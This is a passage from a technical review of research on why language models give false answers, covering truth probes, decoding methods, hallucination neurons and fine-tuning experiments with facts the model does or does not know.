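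The 77.9% for Llama-2 is probably too high as an estimate of how often the model had the fact. The right answer has 32 chances to reach the top 1% (320 tokens), one in each layer. If its rank were random and independent in each layer, it would reach the top 1% at least once about 28% of the time. A plausible answer can also rank high when the model has no information about the person. For the invented chemist Marta Zielińska, the Polish surname alone might lift every large Polish town into the top 1%, and the test would then count her birthplace as retrieved. The test would be stronger with a control that measured how often equally plausible wrong answers pass the same threshold.

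The figures also don't rank the models neatly, because the question sets differ. For each model, Yu and colleagues dropped questions where none of the most likely tokens was a capitalized word, which left about 51,000 questions for Llama-2 and 32,000 for GPT-J.

### Wrong choices despite the relevant facts

Extraction failures imply that a model can hold a fact and still answer wrongly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested for this from the outside, in much newer models. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist it describes. The models also answered two direct questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. None had web access. The study, from July 2026, covers eight model settings,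 of which these are five:

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both direct answers were right | Share of wrong choices with both direct answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
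| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |

In every setting, at most 5.5% of the wrong choices came with both direct answers wrong. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight settings made no errors and the worst made 3.4%. The models could compare two profiles in front of them, so the trouble lay in recalling and applying the deciding fact. (Gemini helped to write the questions, which makes its low error rate hard to compare with the others.)

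Another 500 questions tested models on everyday choices where the prompt states the deciding constraint. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a car wash is 50 metres away, which suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues explain such errors as shortcuts, in which an association frequent in the training text outweighs the one the prompt calls for. Their theorem gives this idea little independent support, because it assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which almost guarantees that the more frequent one wins. The simplest version of the idea, that models favor the more famous person, also failed their own test. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but in only 45 to 57% of the errors. They suggest that the shortcut is instead a link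 between a person and a particular award, employer or field.

They describe their evidence as behavioral because they did not look inside the models, so it cannot show whether these errors are the extraction failures that Yu's group found in Llama-2. Choosing the wrong scientist from two named ones is also a different mistake from inventing a birthplace. Still, the results make it hard to attribute all false answers to missing knowledge, even in models from 2026.

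### Probes for truth

If a model can hold the right answer while giving a wrong one, its activations might reveal the error. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tested this idea in 2023 on Llama-2 7B and OPT-6.7B, an earlier open model from Meta. In the design described by *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the model reads a true or false statement, and a probe (a small neural network with three hidden layers) uses the activations from one of the model's layers to predict whether the statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate probe for each of five layers, from the 16th to the 32nd. They used statements about five topics for training and tested on the topic they had left out, so that a probe could not succeed by learning one subject's vocabulary.

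The probes were accurate, but the statements they learned from were all affirmative. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), later researchers concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training statements but not beyond them. A probe might, for example, detect that two names often occur together, and would then label both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. *Truth is Universal* still considers other work compelling evidence that models represent truth as a direction in their activations. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) is more skeptical. It applied probes, including Azaria and Mitchell's, to altered versions of the statements, and its subtitle attributes truthfulness representations to "superficial resemblance".

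Hu and colleagues also gave the probe a hard practical test, using Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the scientist questions. They measured the chance that the probe rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, where 50% is guessing. The probe scored 65.7% overall and 67.1% on questions where the model had both facts. Methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers scored 53 to 58%, because the model was often confidently wrong. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 98.7%, but it had evidence that the probes lacked. On this test, the activations contained some signal of error, but too little to detect errors reliably.

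### Inference-time intervention and DoLa

Even an accurate truth probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used probe findings to change the model's activations. They use questions with answers marked true or false to find attention heads whose activations separate the two, and the direction in which the activations for true answers differ from those for false ones. While the model generates text, they shift the activations of those heads along that direction, leaving the weights unchanged. They tested the method on the first LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna.

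*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) changes the decoding rule instead. It applies the logit lens to an earlier layer and favors tokens whose probability grows between that layer and the final one. In a made-up example, an early layer completes "The capital of Australia is" with Sydney at 50% and Canberra at 10%, and the final layer gives Sydney 45% and Canberra 40%. Greedy decoding picks Sydney. The log of the ratio of final-layer to early-layer probability is −0.11 for Sydney and 1.39 for Canberra, so DoLa picks Canberra. The method relies on factual knowledge entering the prediction in later layers, as extraction by upper attention layers would suggest.

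*Attributive Reasoning for Hallucination Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both methods on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. In the table, "best answer" is the share of questions on which the model gives the best true answer more probability than any false one, and "probability on truth" is the share of the model's probability that goes to true answers.

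| | LLaMA 7B, best answer | LLaMA 7B, probability on truth | Llama-2 7B, best answer | Llama-2 7B, probability on truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 23.6% | 41.2% | 37.6% | 54.6% |
| ITI | 25.9% | not reported | 37.0% | 54.7% |
| DoLa | 32.0% | 52.2% | 33.0% | 60.8% |

ITI made almost no difference to Llama-2, and its gain on the first LLaMA was small for a test of 817 questions. DoLa clearly helped LLaMA, but on Llama-2 it improved one measure and worsened the other. A truth direction that a probe can find may therefore have little influence on a model's choices, at least when ITI is used to shift it.

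Yu and colleagues tested the decoding method DoLa on Llama 2-Chat 7B with questions they had sorted by whether the unmodified model answered them correctly. On Natural Questions, DoLa correctly answered 27.0% of reworded questions that the model had originally got wrong, but kept 69.6% of the answers it had originally got right. If those rates held across a whole test, DoLa would lower accuracy for any model that was already right more than 47% of the time. On TruthfulQA, DoLa did better, correcting 43.4% of wrong answers and keeping 81.0% of right ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model more often lacks the knowledge needed for Natural Questions, which decoding cannot supply, while TruthfulQA requires it to reject a tempting wrong answer. They give no score for the unmodified model on the reworded questions, so some of the apparent corrections may come from the rewording alone.

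### Known-entity features

A model that could detect an unfamiliar name would have a basis for declining to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. They found directions that separate names the model recognizes from names it does not, including the names of athletes and films.

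Pushing activations one way along these directions made the chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, while pushing them the other way made it invent attributes for unknown entities instead of declining to answer. The interventions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt, which connects recognition to the extraction step.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the directions they learned also changed refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning for chat repurposed an existing signal. This fits Zucchet's finding that a model is less confident about people it never saw in training. A base model may already encode that a name is unfamiliar, and further training could make its responses depend on that signal.

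### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim in *H-Neurons* that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons (single units inside an MLP) are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate. They gave six models trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, collected right and wrong answers, and measured each neuron's contribution while the model wrote the answer itself. They then trained a linear classifier with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. H-Neurons are those left with a positive weight, meaning higher activity predicts a wrong answer.

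| Detection accuracy | TriviaQA, H-Neurons | TriviaQA, random neurons | Invented entities, H-Neurons | Invented entities, random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |

H-Neurons predicted errors better than an equal number of random neurons in every case except Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented entities, where they did worse. Gao and colleagues did not test Llama-2. They report that neurons found in the fine-tuned models still predict errors in their base models, which suggests that the signal arises in pretraining.

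In addition to probing, Gao and colleagues intervened on the H-Neurons by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as a question about a cat's feathers), follow misleading context, drop a correct answer when the user objected, and obey harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency to comply. These tests do not measure whether turning the neurons down reduces false answers to ordinary factual questions.

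In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, and their probes again predicted errors. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a probe using nine of 348,160 neurons gave a wrong answer a higher error score than a right one 81% of the time. They kept only questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or in none, which made the test easier.

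Switching off those nine "hallucination neurons" lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop was specific to the chosen nine. Cavus and colleagues regard the result as confirming a causal effect because the drop was statistically significant, but a small loss of accuracy offers no way to reduce fabrication.

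The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons that the method selected for Gemma across three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it had left out. Refitting the classifier on resampled data changed much of the selection, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a classifier that can keep only a few chooses among them more or less by chance. Gao's group found activity that predicts errors, but their method does not establish which neurons cause them.

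## Experiments on fine-tuning with facts the model does not know

The target answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually include some facts that the base model lacks. Suppose one example asks where the chemist Marta Zielińska comes from and gives Radom as the answer. If her name never appeared in the model's earlier training data, the model might memorize the fact. It might also learn to name some Polish town whenever it is asked where an unfamiliar Polish chemist comes from. In 2023 several researchers, including John Schulman, suggested that such examples teach models to fabricate even though the answers are true.

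Four studies from 2024 to 2026 tested this idea by controlling which facts went into fine-tuning. In this section, hallucination means a false answer about the world. Two of the studies count only false answers to questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning.

### Sorting facts by what a model already knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They took questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata, and put each one to the base model with 10 different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they collected the greedy answer and 16 sampled answers, which makes 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the questions into four categories:

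| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | all right | not considered | founder of Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some right | not considered | capital of Toledo District (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none right | at least one right | Scott McGrew's job (journalist) |
| Unknown | none right | none right | location of Benedict (Hubbard County) |

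About a third of the questions were Unknown and about a quarter were HighlyKnown. The Unknown label seems reliable, because no fine-tuned model in the main comparison answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. But some of these facts may still be in the weights, because Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can store a fact in a form that questions don't retrieve.

The WeaklyKnown label is less reliable because it could reflect a lucky guess. If the model answers "journalist" 3% of the time when asked about any unfamiliar person's job, that answer would appear at least once in 160 independent samples 99% of the time.

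### The damage from learning unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share of Unknown questions from 0 to 100%. No subject of a test question appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining. They compared two training lengths. Early stopping ended training when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set). The long runs lasted 50 epochs, by which time the model reproduced every training answer.

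With early stopping, deleting the Unknown questions from a training set hardly changed test accuracy, so their only harm had been to take the place of more useful questions. After 50 epochs, deleting them made a large difference, which grew with their share of the training set. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones, so by the point of early stopping it had learned most of the Known answers and few of the Unknown ones.

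The clearest results come from sets made up of a single category:

| Training set | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
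| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The base model had answered the HighlyKnown questions correctly with every prompt, but after 50 epochs on Unknown facts it got almost half of them wrong. Training for the same number of epochs on the same number of HighlyKnown facts did almost no damage, so long training alone can't explain the drop. MaybeKnown facts made the best training set. With early stopping, they raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% for the HighlyKnown set. Training on facts the model knows less reliably therefore seems to help it use that kind of knowledge.

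Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a linear formula to the results after every epoch:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half of the set is Unknown and the model has learned all the Known examples, then learning all the Unknown ones should lower accuracy by $8.3 \times 0.5$, or about 4.2 points. In the run, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs, which is also 4.2 points.

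The harm extends to questions about relations that were absent from training. On seven such relations, the two coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. For instance, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model somewhat worse at naming company founders.

Replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know" removed most of the overfitting. With early stopping, the model trained on the relabelled half-Unknown set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It was therefore right on 36.3% of all questions and wrong on 22.4%, while the model trained without relabelling was right on 43.0% and wrong on 57.0%. Relabelling thus reduced the share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by about 35.

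These results come from one model and from short answers. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that when the model no longer answers a question correctly after fine-tuning, it may have forgotten the fact, or it may still hold the fact but fail to use it. They report that Meta applied the findings to Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

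### Blind guesses in Llama-2 7B

A wrong answer about something the model never knew is a different matter, and Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what determines its content. They propose that a model that can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training examples can still lower its training loss by learning what those answers look like as a group. They call the best response that ignores the question a "blind guess". In symbols, it is

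$$G = \underset{P}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{i \in U} \ell(P, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $\ell$ is the training loss. The guess is blind because $P$ is a single distribution over answers, used for every question. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is lowest when $P$ matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will fall back on this distribution when a user asks about something it doesn't know.

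They tested the prediction on Llama-2 7B with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D. They called a question unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70% (a loss above 0.36). They trained one model on data in which all four letters were equally common. For a second model, the familiar questions kept this balance, but the targets for unfamiliar questions were 50% B and 50% C.

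Guessing uniformly over four letters gives a loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, per question. If the answer is always B or C, splitting the probability equally between those two gives a loss of only $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A model trained on such questions could thus halve its loss on unfamiliar ones without learning any of the answers.

Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. The models' other training settings were identical, so the unfamiliar examples caused the difference.

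TriviaQA, where the answers are free text, allowed a test of abstention. Here a question counted as unfamiliar if the base model got more than 6 of 12 sampled answers wrong. Kang and colleagues compared three ways of labelling the training data:

- With the true answer for every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and the true answer for the rest, it increasingly answered "I don't know" instead.
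- With the same number of "I don't know" labels, but assigned without regard to familiarity, its answers no longer varied with how familiar the question was.

The third model is a control. Its training data contained "I don't know" as often as the second model's did, so training a model to say the phrase is not enough to teach it when to say it. The "I don't know" labels have to be assigned to questions that this particular model can't answer, and a list of such questions made for another model may be wrong for this one.

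### Rewards for abstaining

Kang and colleagues found the same fallback in reinforcement learning, where models respond to unfamiliar questions with whatever earns the highest average reward on them. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version and scored 0 in the other.

Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right. The expected reward for answering is

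$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

The expected score for answering, $5p - 3$, is never below −3, so if abstaining also scores −3, guessing never lowers the model's expected score. If abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when $5p - 3 > 0$, which requires confidence above 60%. Kalai's formula for penalties gives the same threshold, since the penalty is 1.5 times the reward and $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$.

A random guess on a four-choice question is right 25% of the time and earns −1.75 points on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining under the first rule but worse than the 0 under the second. As the questions became less familiar, the models trained with the first rule moved towards random guesses and those trained with the second moved towards abstaining, on both MMLU and TriviaQA. Before reinforcement learning, though, Kang and colleagues had used SFT to teach the models to abstain on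 about half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA ones. The experiment therefore shows that rewards can direct abstention to the right questions, but it doesn't test whether they can produce abstention in a model that never abstains.

Kang and colleagues also found blind guessing in reward models. They trained some to label answers as correct or incorrect, with unfamiliar examples that were either all correct or all incorrect. The models then tended to give any unfamiliar answer the same label as those examples, whether or not the answer was true. A reward model trained mostly on good answers about obscure subjects may therefore rate fabrications about them as correct, a risk the same team went on to study in long-form text.

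### Self-distillation and frozen layers

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, returned to the loss of known facts during fine-tuning. They trained their main model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts.

Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the Unknown facts out, accuracy stayed high throughout. They compared several ways of limiting the damage:

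| Training method | Accuracy on held-out known facts | Accuracy on the new facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known facts only | 95.8% | not trained |
| Standard fine-tuning on both | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 78.2% | 94.1% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Training the attention layers alone kept held-out accuracy at 0.931 because the model learned almost none of the new facts. It still learned to answer in the right format, so this is a reasonable choice for changing a model's style without changing its knowledge. According to one passage in the paper's appendix, training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting. This contradicts the paper's tables, so the result needs checking on other models. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, gave only modest protection against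 forgetting.

Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts but penalizes changes to its other predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then continued training on both sets of facts with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\big)$$

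The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the teacher's, after a temperature setting softens or sharpens both, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With this loss, the model's score on held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

The penalty applies only to the training questions, so it protects the held-out facts indirectly. In a further test, it worked almost as well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but covering 76 random tokens gave no protection. The protection seems to come from preserving the teacher's relative probabilities for plausible answers.

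Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B behaved similarly. Standard fine-tuning left their held-out accuracy at about 85%, 11 to 12 points lower than after training on known facts alone, and self-distillation recovered all but 2 or 3 of those points. Accuracy fell more on facts the models had known less firmly, dropping 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown questions under standard fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried more ordinary training data, 15,000 examples from the Alpaca set of instructions and responses. A second language model found examples that contained facts and wrote questions about them. The test used 229 held-out questions that Qwen 2.5-1.5B reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any run, self-distillation 1.7 points below and attention-only training 0.9 points below.

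These results are less convincing than those on EntityQuestions. A fall of 7.4 points is only about 17 questions. The highest accuracy (86.9%) came from standard fine-tuning after three of its five epochs, and stopping there would have kept more known facts than either remedy did at any stage. Standard fine-tuning finished only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the model before fine-tuning. The remedies did not greatly harm response quality. An automatic judge preferred the model's response to a reference response 50.5% of the time after standard fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training, but these differences are small for a test of 200 instructions.

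### Name-like and random identifiers

Why should learning one fact damage another? Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations:

- The model copies the behavior of answering without knowledge, and the habit spreads to questions it could have answered properly.
- The model has limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones.
- New facts interfere with old facts that have similar internal representations.

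One experiment used invented places, each assigned a real country. Some places had name-like identifiers made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question format, the countries and the number of facts were the same for both kinds of identifier, and the model learned all the new facts in every run.

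Fine-tuning on a million places with name-like names lowered accuracy on real held-out places by 39 points. When the places had random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by no more than 4 points at any scale from a thousand facts to a million. If the model were losing accuracy because it had copied the behavior of answering questions about unfamiliar places, the drops should have been similar, since both datasets train that behavior. Limited capacity should also have produced similar drops, because the model has to store a million new facts in either case.

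Rough arithmetic also makes limited capacity an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy. Picking one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so storing the country of each of a million places takes about 8 million bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, a 1.5-billion-parameter model can hold about 3 billion bits. Even if the model were already full, making room for another 0.3% should not reduce its accuracy by 39 points.

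Kaplan and colleagues then made intermediate identifiers by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like identifier with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the identifiers were to those of real cities:

| Identifier | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy after 10,000 new facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
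| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains the pattern. As in Meng's work on editing, it treats a stored fact as a link from a key vector, which represents the subject, to an output vector for the answer. When training links a new key $k_{\text{new}}$ to an answer $a$, the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject changes by

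$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output vectors of the two answers, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar. A random identifier has a key less similar to Milan's, so learning a fact about it changes the answer for Milan less. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions that the experiments break, such as that no two new facts have the same answer. Kaplan and colleagues use the derivation only to predict which conditions will do more damage.

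The evidence favors interference but doesn't fully rule out copied behavior. A model might learn to guess countries for anything that looks like a place name, and treat "Loc_fcfb46ee" as a separate kind of question. That habit would also spread more easily from more name-like identifiers. The drift in the representations of held-out places gives some further support to interference. It was about 5% in the first epoch in all conditions, then rose to about 11% with name-like identifiers but stayed near 5% with random identifiers, and with name-like ones under self-distillation. Interference predicts this extra drift, while a new habit of guessing wouldn't require it.

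### Popular and obscure facts

Fine-tuning can also do harm when the model has already seen the facts. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, first showed this with a small simulated model. The model had seen every fact in pretraining and could produce each one in the original format, but needed fine-tuning to answer in a new format. Accuracy was about 10 points higher after fine-tuning on the most frequent facts than after fine-tuning on the rarest. More pretraining narrowed the gap, which suggests that it matters how strongly a fact is stored, as well as whether it is stored.

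The next experiments used Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B. In a controlled test, the answer to every training question was USA for countries, soccer for sports, and actor for occupations. One training set used popular subjects, such as the actress Vanessa Angel, and the other used obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The two sets contained the same answers, so the difference came from the subjects.

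The gap was close to zero for the most popular fifth of test questions and widened as less popular ones were included. Fine-tuning on famous people is therefore the better choice even for a model meant to answer questions about obscure ones.

Ghosal and colleagues divided a training set of MMLU history questions by how well the base model already predicted the answers. Llama-2 scored 61.4% after training on the better-known questions, 55.6% after training on the lesser-known ones, and 58.8% after training on the whole set. Adding the lesser-known questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, even though the team tuned the stopping point for each set. Gekhman, by contrast, found that early stopping made Unknown facts harmless. The different tasks and models could explain the conflicting results.

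Their explanation is a shortcut. A model asked for someone's occupation can use the name, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation. If the name gives little help during fine-tuning, training shifts attention from the name to the wording of the question. The same wording occurs in questions about everyone else, so the shift affects them too. In a one-layer transformer, Ghosal and colleagues prove that a fact comes out wrong once

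$$\text{attention to the subject} \le \frac{d}{S}$$

where $S$ is the strength of the link from the subject to its answer and $d$ is a constant. Weakly stored facts fail first, which matches the widening gap, and they fail while still in the weights. In Llama, the models trained on popular subjects did attend more to the subject than those trained on obscure ones.

That difference in attention may accompany the errors without causing them. In Kaplan's experiment, training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training the whole model, and training only the attention layers did little. The damage therefore did not require changes to the attention weights. This evidence is not conclusive, because half of Kaplan's training examples were well-known facts, which counteract the shortcut according to Ghosal's theory. Changes in the feed-forward layers can also alter where later layers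 attend. Still, a shift in the attention weights is unlikely to be the main cause of the 15-point fall.

### Errors on unfamiliar and familiar questions

Kang and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues mostly describe different errors. Kang and colleagues predict which blind guess a model will make when it never had the knowledge to answer a question. Kaplan and colleagues explain how interference causes a model to get questions wrong that it answered reliably before fine-tuning. A model could make both errors in one session, for example by guessing the wrong country for a village it does not know and then placing Milan in Greece.

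The two effects also fit different stages of training. Blind guessing is useful to the model before it has learned the individual unfamiliar facts, whereas interference grows as it learns them. Gekhman's training curves are consistent with both effects, since the model learns few Unknown facts at first and later memorizes them while losing other facts. Zucchet's models trained from scratch similarly learned the overall distribution of answers before they learned about individuals.

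Kaplan's experiment with random identifiers is not evidence against Kang's hypothesis. The experiment tests the copied-behavior explanation, a stronger claim that training a model to answer questions without knowing the answers also makes it worse at answering familiar ones. Kang's group did not claim this, and in their tests the models still favored the right answers on familiar questions.

Kang and colleagues say that their hypothesis covers entirely unfamiliar questions and that partial familiarity needs more work. The large losses on MaybeKnown facts, which the model half knows, could mean that a blind guess overrides a weak memory, or that interference more easily disrupts facts the model held with little confidence. An experiment could separate these explanations by pairing name-like places with one group of countries and random identifiers with another. Blind guesses that ignore the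 question should include countries from both groups, while interference should mainly produce errors from the group paired with the name-like places.

Labelling unfamiliar questions "I don't know" teaches the model a better response to them and removes the new facts that would interfere with old ones. Self-distillation protects old facts, but its teacher was trained only to answer, so the model does not learn to abstain on unfamiliar questions, such as those about Marta Zielińska.

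## Supervised fine-tuning meant to reduce fabrication

If fine-tuning on the wrong examples can make a model fabricate more, better ones might make it fabricate less. Researchers have tried two kinds of example. Some pair a text with a reply that stays within it, while others pair questions the model can't answer with "I don't know". Hallucination means content that the text does not support in the work on supplied texts, and a false answer about the world in the work on abstention.

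### Control tokens

A model that imitates the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia picks up their unsupported chat along with the facts. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, left the replies unchanged but labelled each one, so that a model could learn to tell the styles apart. They used three automatic measures:

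- Whether the reply contains "I" or another first-person singular pronoun. In the training data, 44% do.
- What share of the reply's words also appear in the supplied text, sorted into high, medium and low.
- Whether a separate classifier judges that the text entails the reply, meaning that the reply must be true if the text is. Only 23% of the training replies pass.

During fine-tuning, special tokens at the start of the input describe the reply that follows. When the model is in use, the tokens always request no first person, high overlap and entailment. The team also tried resampling, which draws up to ten replies until one passes all three checks. The results for GPT-2, on topics that occur in the training data, were as follows:

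| GPT-2 | Replies without first person | Words found in the text | Replies judged entailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.9% | 56.1% | 34.2% |
| Control tokens | 99.3% | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| Resampling | 75.1% | 70.4% | 71.4% |
| Both | 99.9% | 83.1% | 93.9% |

These scores overstate how well the method works, because Rashkin and colleagues used the same measures to label the training replies and, when resampling, to select the output. They therefore gave more weight to human ratings, but collected these for T5, not GPT-2. On a five-point scale, control tokens raised T5's rating for faithfulness to the text from 3.66 to 4.64 and lowered its rating for relevance to the conversation from 4.84 to 4.66.

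Some of GPT-2's replies show the same drawback. When a speaker said that even riding a bike was hard without a sense of balance, GPT-2 with control tokens replied with a fact about unicycles and mountain biking. The tokens also don't help the model reason from the text. When asked whether George Foreman invented the grill he promoted, GPT-2 answered yes with and without control tokens, although the supplied text credited Michael Boehm.

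Rashkin and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which did about as well. They trained T5 on only the roughly 12,000 replies that passed all three checks, and the classifier labeled 91.9% of its output as entailed, compared with 89.0% for control tokens alone and 94.0% for control tokens with resampling. The main advantage of control tokens is that one model can still write in several styles.

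### FaithDial and edited replies

Filtering discards most of the data and can break up conversations. In *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) instead paid crowd workers to rewrite the unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers replaced whatever the source text did not support with a paraphrase of something it did. If the text did not answer the other speaker's question, they had to acknowledge this in the new reply and offer something relevant from the text. In one conversation, a human had replied "I absolutely love to surf". In the edited version, the speaker says that it is a bot and cannot surf, then explains what a surfer does.

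Workers classed 20.9% of the informed speaker's original replies as faithful and 71.4% as containing hallucinations. Most of the rest were empty remarks or unhelpful answers. The workers changed 84.7% of the informed speaker's replies. Three new workers then checked 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful.

FaithDial makes it possible to test whether the training data causes fabrication, which the earlier audit of dialogue data could not do. The same pretrained GPT-2 can be trained on either the original data or the FaithDial version, and the results compared. A classifier trained to spot unsupported replies flagged 60.1% of GPT-2's replies after training on the original data and 5.8% after training on FaithDial. The improvement did not come from extra examples, since the FaithDial training set was only about a third as large.

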